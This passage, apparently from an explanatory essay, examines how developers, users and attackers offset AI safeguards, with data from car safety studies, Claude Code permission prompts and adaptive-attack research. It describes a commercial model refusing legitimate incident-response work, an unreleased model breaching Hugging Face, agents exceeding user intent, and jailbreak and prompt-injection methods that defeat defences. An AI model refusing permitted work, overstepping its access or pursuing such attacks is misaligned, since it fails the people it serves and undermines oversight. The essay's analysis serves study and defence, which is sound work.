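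OpenAI has since moved in that direction. In April 2025, it still relied on its models' limitations to keep them safe. By December, it was planning as though each new model might reach "High" capability in cybersecurity, the second-highest level on its scale, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for its unreleased model Astra. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its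 largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

This is the kind of restraint that Trammell's argument depends on, because OpenAI will go ahead with a more capable model if the safeguards prove good enough. It is hard to say how much OpenAI is holding back, since two weeks is a short delay and the announcement doesn't give the length of the other one. Trammell's model also leaves out the computing power that safeguards use. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. The extra computing slows the developer down, which works against compensation.

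Holding back doesn't always reduce risk, either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which a slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to the dangers of that level. The delay reduces risk only if the added knowledge lowers it more than the longer exposure raises it. If a safeguard shortens a delay that was barely reducing risk, the lost delay should offset little of the safeguard's benefit.

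### The climber and the chalk

Safety work might also backfire without anyone deciding to take more risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may let AI systems become more powerful before they fail, making the failure worse. They compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is four feet up and certain to fall. The chalk improves her grip but won't prevent the fall, so she climbs higher first and dies from the fall instead of breaking a few bones.

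The argument has four premises:

- We are sure that an AI safety failure will occur. The philosophers suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

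Together, the premises imply that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not enable the scalpel to become more dangerous over time.

The argument that safety measures backfire depends mostly on failure being certain. Suppose that without safety measures a failure is certain and does 100 units of damage. If the measures make failure 1.5 times as bad but halve the chance that it ever happens, expected damage falls to 75. The damage would have to more than double for the measures to backfire. Cappelen and colleagues call people who hope for such a drop in the chance of failure optimists, and reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They think this is unlikely because safety depends on fallible people and devices. It also requires increasing precision, while random exertions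 of power are enough to cause harm. Even if AI strengthens protection and attack equally, chance fluctuations will sometimes put attack ahead, and the later that happens, the more power is involved.

These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but unless damage can grow without limit, they don't rule out safety improving enough to outweigh the growth in damage. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until a failure could cause that much damage. They doubt there is a maximum, since an AI could do worse than kill everyone. But if extinction is close to the maximum, delaying a failure that would already cause extinction adds little damage and gives people more years to live.

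Another objection is that the total harm matters more than the harm from the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. We should obviously do so, even though it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly. They answer that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. They add that an AI industry that looks safe attracts more money and might reach the final catastrophe sooner. But they agree that the overall effect is complicated, so the argument is much weaker here than for the single climb.

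They also consider measures that limit the damage after a failure, as a net would for the climber. They think these measures face the same obstacles as prevention and could make things worse by delaying some failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because a climber can use them to climb more safely and can also grab one as she falls. Many real safeguards could work like the handles. An account ban, for instance, makes misuse less likely and also stops misuse that has already started.

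The argument is even weaker against a pause in AI development, which keeps the climber from going higher. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their argument. Philosophers have published little in direct reply. The closest is Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025), which criticizes *AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by some of Cappelen's group. Svarc argues that the later paper fails to establish that extremely powerful AI systems will engage in destructive conflict with humanity. If Svarc is right, there is also reason to doubt that a final catastrophe is certain.

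### When rivals make compensation stronger

A racing driver has more reason than a commuter to use better brakes to drive faster, because a little extra speed can decide who wins. AI developers may be in a similar position to the racing driver. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of this situation, which anyone can explore by changing its settings.

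In the model, each company faces a curve showing the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so the company can offer the same performance more safely, better performance at the old level of safety, or something in between. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that competition pushes companies towards performance and can erase the benefit of the breakthrough. Compensation is also stronger when a disaster would harm people outside the company and when nobody regulates the technology.

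A small invented contest shows how rivalry can use up a safety gain completely. Two developers compete for a prize worth V. Each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, and the chance that everyone survives is exp(−combined capability/S). Each developer also values survival itself at k, whether it wins or loses. In equilibrium,

combined capability = S × V/(V + 2k)

If V = 2 and k = 1, combined capability is S/2, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, for every value of S. Doubling the safety work leads both developers to double their capability, so the offset is 100%. A single developer would win the prize anyway and gain nothing by taking more risk. Raising the prize, V, to 6 lowers the chance of survival to 0.47. Making defeat look worse also lowers it, because k then shrinks relative to V.

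Compensation stops when companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where they can't easily improve performance. If neither developer in the invented contest can go beyond a capability of 1, increasing S to 8 raises survival to 0.78. Companies that care little about safety are more likely to be at the boundary already, so a safety breakthrough may help most where companies are least careful. More cautious companies still have room to improve performance, so small safety improvements may not reduce risk until a much larger one takes them to the boundary. The boundary can move if safer methods encourage researchers to invent more powerful ones.

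The group thinks a complete reversal, in which a breakthrough raises total risk, is highly unlikely in practice. In its model, a reversal requires that the breakthrough make systems safer at every level of performance and that one particular formula determine the winner. Trammell models a single developer, so he needs no such formula, but his basic model also assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability. Many actual safeguards don't meet that condition. For example, a classifier trained on the current model's answers may need a lot of new work before it can protect the next model.

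The outcome also depends on who is ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states competing over a dangerous technology. If the states are highly hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it waits. When neither state is using the riskiest versions of the technology, making those versions safer gives each a reason to switch to them, which reduces or reverses the benefit.

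People in an experiment behaved somewhat like the state that falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also reacted to their opponent's earlier actions. This supports the idea that competition itself makes people take risks, whatever their general attitude to risk. But the participants were playing a game, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how strongly an AI company's board would react.

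More resources don't necessarily make a race safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer divide its computing power between safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise with computing power spent on safety, to the power α, and fall with performance, to the power θ. Performance in turn rises with computing power spent on it, to the power β. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

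c^(α − θβ)

With α and β both at 0.5, doubling all spending cuts the odds of a safe outcome by about 29% if θ is 2, but raises them by about 19% if θ is 0.5. So cheaper computing power helps only if safety can keep up with performance. Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. A very large subsidy improves safety, because the developer can win easily and spend the rest on safety. That result assumes the prize for winning is fixed, as in the invented contest.

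### Rules that depend on a rival's behaviour

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause as soon as OpenAI published it.

The most important condition for competition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 95% of attacks, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop 40%. Under this condition alone, the first company could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 41%. If every careful company adopted the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company. OpenAI also sets a condition on the overall risk of severe harm, which should prevent most of this weakening, but OpenAI judges for itself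 whether it has met that condition.

The rival clause may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its announcement that month, OpenAI promised a broader approach covering both training and deployment, and did not mention the clause.

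A clause like this can also affect rivals before anyone uses it. A company has less to gain from lowering its standards if it expects others to match them, because it won't keep the advantage for long. This could discourage the first careless release. But a company that is already behind may care more about reaching the market quickly than about how its rivals respond later, and the race experiment suggests that people who are behind are the most willing to take the risk.

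### How a weak standard can lower safety

Regulation could stop companies from using every safety gain to increase capability, but it can also lead a developer to do less safety work because someone else is doing more. Trammell's model can't show this because it leaves out the developer's own safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this possibility with two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

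The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. The generalist brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, so both companies have some reason to invest even without regulation. Each company's costs grow with the square of its own contribution.

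In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of its contribution. Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, the final level is 0.5, and each earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49. The generalist knows that the specialist must meet this standard regardless, so it contributes nothing. The specialist does all the work and stops at 0.49. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

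If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. A standard above 0.5 can't lower safety as long as the specialist stays in business. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this type of game, whenever both companies get some of the revenue, there is a weak standard that lowers safety if it applies only to the specialist.

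A standard on both companies can do much better. If the generalist must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must bring it to 1, each contributes 0.5 and earns 0.25. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. A simple promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the generalist had contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, leaving the generalist with a profit of 0.125. The regulation lets each company rely on the other to do its share, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

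Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Weak standards aimed mainly at the specialist again backfired when they were just below the level of safety the companies would have chosen without a standard. But the model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly, and that customers pay for safety. Customers might pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they have much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. If customers don't pay for that kind of safety, the generalist may have little voluntary safety work to cut.

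### Have safeguards brought releases forward?

Under safety frameworks, safeguards plausibly affect release dates. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before the company can deploy a model with High capability, so better safeguards can permit a release that would otherwise have to wait. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that the framework doesn't commit the company to much because it sets no level of assurance for those safeguards.

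The timing of actual releases is hard to interpret. According to Axios, OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might increase the risk of bioweapons, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. The safeguards may have made a July release possible, or OpenAI may have planned that date all along. In a clearer example, a wide safety margin allowed Anthropic to release Claude Fable 5 early. Even this example doesn't establish the size of the offset, which also depends on how much harm occurred in the extra time and how much the safeguard prevented.

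Nobody appears to have measured the offset for AI developers. That would require knowing what a company would have released, when and to whom, if the safeguard had failed its tests. Companies could make this much easier by writing down their release plans before they see the test results and letting an outside auditor compare the plans with what they later do. For example, if a company planned to give a model to 200 businesses whatever the test results, but opened it to everyone after a good result, the auditor would have a record of its response.

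If a company would never have released the model without the safeguard, the fixed-usage effect compares the protected model with a hypothetical unprotected release. If the comparison is instead with no release, the safeguard made possible all of the model's harms and benefits. A company that strictly follows its own framework will be in this position with every model it rates High.

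## How ordinary users respond to safeguards

Users decide how carefully to read a model's output many times a day, far more often than its developer decides how widely to release it. A safeguard can make users less careful by making the system seem safe. If it keeps blocking harmless requests, they may find a way around it or switch to a product that doesn't block them. These users intend no harm and are mostly trying to save time.

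Researchers have studied the loss of care for fifty years, mostly in drivers.

### Car safety rules

In the late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths. Over time, they seemed to save some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman thought drivers were trading some of their added safety for "driving intensity", meaning more speed and thrills. He also thought the engineers had ignored how much safety people would have demanded without regulation.

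A complete offset can be a rational choice. In a model from LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a driver chooses an accident risk x between 0 and 1. Driving intensity is S × x, where S measures how safe the car is, and the driver's satisfaction is

(1 − x) × S × x

This is highest at x = 0.5 for any S. If engineers double S, the driver drives twice as intensely and has just as many accidents. Drivers with other preferences would keep some of the added safety, so the size of the offset has to be measured from data.

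Peltzman's data drew heavy criticism. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected to his aggregated death rates and proxy measures. When Robertson accounted for which vehicles were involved and removed the proxies, Peltzman's model showed that regulation had reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, found some offsetting, but much less than the engineering gains. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used a richer data set and found little or no offsetting.

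In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. But one critic, Robertson, found no support for the theory in the data.

Seat belt laws allow a better test, because US states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997 to study deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts don't protect these people, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in these groups should rise.

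In a simple comparison, more people outside cars died where more drivers wore seat belts. But more people inside cars died there too, which suggests that people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time and used only changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. They found that a 1% rise in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

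This doesn't rule out compensation. The margin of error includes a rise of about 0.2% in deaths outside cars for each 1% rise in belt use. At that rate, raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would kill roughly 280 more people outside cars each year. Cohen and Einav estimated that the same change would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives, so a full offset is very unlikely. Their estimate was still well below the federal government's figure of 5,536. Careless driving is a doubtful explanation for the gap, because it should also have raised deaths outside cars.

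The result has held up fairly well. Anderson, Liang and Sabia reproduced it in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022) and added 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked a switch to these stricter laws with more deaths outside cars.

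### Racing drivers

*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used records from NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, to study how drivers react when their cars become safer. Racing removes many of the differences in weather, traffic, alcohol use and other factors that affect road accidents. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the main data covered 1972 to 1993, and a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Five veteran drivers whom Sobel and Nesbit followed separately also had more accidents as their cars got safer.

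For a rough estimate of the offset, suppose that the improvement cuts the chance of injury in an accident by 10% and that drivers have 2% more accidents. Out of every 100 injuries, the improvement alone would leave 90. The extra accidents would raise that to 91.8, offsetting 18% of the reduction. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, reports that a later study by Andrew Maness of 662 races from 1994 to 2013 found an increase in recklessness of up to 3.8%. The same calculation then gives an offset of up to 34%.

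NASCAR also required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that the rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger for spectators and pit crews, who weren't wearing the restraint. The restraint almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, according to a summary of the study on Econlib, an economics site.

Formula One drivers may have completely offset the benefits of safety changes by driving differently. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But this estimate covers only eleven seasons of a sport with few drivers.

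### Why offsets differ

The clearest evidence of compensation comes from racing, and even large samples of ordinary drivers with seat belts show little of it. This makes sense, since squeezing through a narrow gap can win a racing driver a place but gets a commuter to work only a minute earlier. Someone using an AI system may be closer to the racing driver if checking answers takes up half the working day, because skipping the checks would save a lot of time.

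People also have to notice a protection to respond to it. Econlib mentions studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. Drivers can feel these brakes working, but few think about their steering column. Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making, concludes more generally that safety measures work better when they are less visible.

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave people an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in laboratory tasks, though the researchers had presented the helmet only as part of the eye tracker and it couldn't protect anyone from those risks. So a reminder of safety may be enough to change behaviour, even if people don't consciously rely on the protection.

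Hiding an AI safeguard from users may not stop them from becoming less careful. If a filter removes many of a chatbot's mistakes, users see fewer and learn to expect fewer. After a few months, they may check the chatbot's answers less, even if they never hear that the filter exists.

### When half the errors disappear

Suppose an AI assistant makes 100 dangerous errors a month. Users catch 60% of them, and the other 40 do harm. The developer adds a filter that removes 50 of the errors. If users still caught 60% of the remaining errors, only 20 would do harm. But users trust the filter and now catch 30%, so 35 do harm. The filter has reduced harm by 12.5% instead of the expected 50%, which means that the drop in users' catch rate has offset 75% of the expected reduction.

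The same filter has very different effects on careful and careless users.

| Share of errors users caught before | Harm before | Harm with the filter, same checking | Harm if the share caught halves | Harm if users stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 27.5 | 50 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 47.5 | 50 |

If a filter removes a larger share of dangerous errors than users were catching, less checking alone can't leave them worse off. Suppose a filter removes half of dangerous errors. Users who used to catch 10% are better off even if they stop checking, but users who used to catch 90% are worse off if they now catch less than 80% of the errors that remain.

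The share of errors that users catch can fall even if they check as carefully as before. If users catch all 60 obvious errors out of 100 but miss the 40 subtle ones, they catch 60%. A filter that removes 50 of the obvious errors leaves 10 obvious and 40 subtle ones, so users now catch 20%. The filter has prevented no harm, because users would have caught the errors it removed. To measure whether users compensate for a filter by checking less, an experimenter would have to show the same planted errors to people who believe a filter is running and to people who don't.

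### Approving an agent's actions

Researchers can observe how closely people check AI more directly with agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file, though they could also let it act without asking. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with Claude Code and its other services, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Blockchain News reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

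The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, attributes the rise both to growing trust and to users learning to change the default settings. Users who disliked the product may also have quit before their 750th session, which would leave more trusting users in the data. Nobody added or removed a safeguard for the comparison, so it is evidence that trust grows with experience, not that safeguards cause carelessness.

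The experienced users still supervised Claude, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble instead. The figures don't show which method catches more mistakes.

Users give permission prompts little attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. The approval rate alone doesn't show inattention, because 97% of the commands could be safe. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

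The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a prompt they have seen many times. Some of it may come from differences between testers, since those who click fastest may also see the most prompts. The testers were working on somebody else's project, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. Still, the bias would have to be very large for a measured rate of 13.6% to be consistent with good supervision.

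Anthropic's change was to make "auto mode" the default for many users in August 2026. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also allow an estimate of what would happen if users trusted the classifier so much that they stopped checking:

| Who reviews the commands | Dangerous commands that get through |
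|---|---|
| Testers only | 910 |
| Testers and the classifier | 110 |
| The classifier only | 116 |

The classifier would stop 800 commands that the testers had approved, whether or not they kept reviewing. If they stopped reviewing altogether, six other commands that only they had caught would get through, offsetting less than 1% of the benefit. The offset is this small because the testers weren't taking much care to begin with.

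Careful users, by contrast, can be worse off if they rely on the classifier. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. A programmer who would have caught 90% of those actions by hand would do worse with that classifier. Anthropic acknowledges this and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

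Users might also respond in ways the experiment doesn't cover, such as reading the finished code less closely because a classifier approved the steps, or giving the agent bigger jobs. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If the classifier works as well as it did in the test, that extra use alone would cancel little of the benefit, because use would have to grow almost eightfold to bring the number of dangerous commands back to 910.

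Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison includes any response users had to the classifier. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

### Turning the safeguard off

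Many Claude Code users had already found ways around the permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

The prompts interrupted these users and were easy to turn off, so the users may have taken more risk for convenience rather than because they felt safe. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks. This is a customer story from a company announcement, but the settings data show that skipping the checks was widespread.

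A strict safeguard can protect people less than a lenient one if more users turn it off. In a hypothetical example, one filter stops 95% of dangerous actions when it is on, but it interrupts so much harmless work that 40% of users turn it off, so it stops only 57% overall. Another filter stops 80% when it is on, but only 5% of users turn it off, so it stops 76% overall. An evaluator who tested both filters with them left on for every user would wrongly choose the strict one. The gap would be larger if the people who turn the strict filter off are those who use the agent most.

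Anthropic designed auto mode with this problem in mind. Its classifier first makes a quick judgement that wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check reviews only the flagged actions and reduces the false positives to 0.4%, but it also raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases. If the classifier blocks something harmless, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job without stopping to ask. Auto mode also ignores the user's broadest permission rules while it is running, so old workarounds don't disable the new safeguard.

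Workarounds can also shift the burden of a safeguard onto other people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and records on the use of AI in scientific publishing. When journals and conferences try to detect AI-written text, authors may paraphrase it to remove signs of AI use, while honest authors risk false accusations and reviewers have more to verify. Wang and colleagues found good evidence that institutions had introduced such controls, but much less direct evidence of how people adapted afterwards.

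### Leaving for a less restricted model

Security teams have the strongest complaints about false positives, because analysing an attack can look like preparing one. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face staff asked a commercial AI model to help investigate. When it refused, they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers.

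Most accounts of such problems come from companies that sell security products. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, says that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response. He argues that defenders now gain less by tolerating refusals, because open-weight models have nearly caught up in reasoning. He wants security teams to track how often their model refuses and to keep a fallback ready. Milner and Weinberger, who work for another vendor, Echo, make a similar case in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*. They report that the open model helped Hugging Face reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours, when it could otherwise have taken days.

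Milner and Weinberger want safeguards to depend on who is asking and what systems that person has authority over. They don't conclude that developers should remove safeguards, since a model that explains an exploit to a defender can also help an attacker improve it. They mention that running the model in-house also had the advantage of keeping passwords and evidence inside Hugging Face. Some security teams would want that even if commercial models never refused their requests.

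One incident can't show how many defenders have stopped using commercial models, or whether they stopped for good. A team that keeps an open-weight model for emergencies may use a commercial one the rest of the time. If it moves all its work to the open-weight model, it loses every safeguard the commercial developer runs, including those that never caused it trouble. The effect on total harm depends on what the team does with the open-weight model. Using it to investigate a break-in on an isolated computer may add almost no risk, while letting it change live systems as an unmonitored agent could add a lot.

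Departures can also make a bad filter look better. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 harmless requests a month. Security teams send 5,000 of them, and the filter blocks 1,000 of those (20%). It blocks only 95 of the other 95,000, so the overall false positive rate is about 1.1%. If the security teams all leave, the rate drops to 0.1%, and the developer may think it has fixed the filter.

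## How attackers adapt to a safeguard

Attackers look for a safeguard's weak points, whereas ordinary users get round it when it is in their way. Attackers also have the advantage of moving second, because the developer has to choose and release a defence first, and attackers can see how it behaves before they choose an attack.

Suppose a filter stops 99 of 100 jailbreaks in a developer's test set, so the developer reports a block rate of 99%. Once attackers learn which jailbreak gets through, they all use it, and the filter no longer stops any of their attacks. The block rate is an average over old attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed or tuned against the particular defence.

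Before chatbots became popular, researchers found that many defences for image classifiers failed against attacks designed to get around them. Changing a few pixels can make a classifier mistake an orange for a banana, and many teams proposed ways to prevent this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference. Seven of them mostly hid the signal that standard attacks follow, without making the classifier much harder to fool. New attacks that didn't need the signal defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. In 2020, Tramèr and others broke thirteen more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

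### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that most people who defend language models tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Some protect against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user.

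The defences relied on carefully worded instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate detectors, or checks based on a secret that attackers weren't supposed to know. The team attacked them by using the model's internal calculations to improve an attack, training an attacking model by rewarding it for success, running a search that kept and varied the most promising attempts, and holding an online contest with more than 500 participants.

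Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two defences based on instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A defence based on training let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

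On a selection of cases that both attacked, the human contestants collectively succeeded in every case and the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant would beat the search.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. Security researchers often make this assumption. Under it, a defence counts as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption, but not if a cluster of ordinary chips could break it in a day.

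The 90% is therefore the success rate of a skilled and well-equipped team, not an estimate of the share of real attackers who will succeed. A defence that takes a day of cluster time to break may stop nearly everyone who would otherwise have tried. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having because they block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. A failed attack also doesn't prove that a defence is sound, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

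### How long does a jailbreak take?

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and just over 7 hours in the other, about 40 times as long.

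The two times measure different kinds of work, because the expert found and applied an already public jailbreak in the 10-minute test but had to invent one in the 7-hour test. Each time also comes from a single search, and how quickly someone has a new idea depends partly on luck. Still, an attacker who can only copy public methods would have succeeded in the first test and probably failed in the second. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. Even so, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

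The time it takes to break one developer's safeguards on one subject is a poor guide to other developers or subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and Davies attributed the improvements to developers' effort and investment. The cost also varies between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models broke for under $300 each, while the other two withstood the attacks.

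In 2026, the Institute's experts tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Finding it took about six hours, Digital Today reports. This is close to the earlier figure of seven hours, but the two tests covered different subjects and models, so they don't establish a trend.

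Expert hours may also become a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An evaluator now has to count computing costs as well as people's time.

Attackers can also make the model itself more useful to them. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes Princeton research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. The researchers assumed an attacker who can retry tasks, revise the agent's instructions and workflow, and train it further within a fixed computing budget. Using one advanced chip for eight hours, at a cost of less than $36, they raised an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting level. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the agent gets immediate feedback on whether an attempt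 worked. The gains depended on whether earlier actions left lasting changes, since an attacker who has already altered a system can't always start again. The exercises aren't real targets, but testing only the unmodified agent would have understated what an attacker can achieve with a very small budget.

### Layered defences and the newest tests

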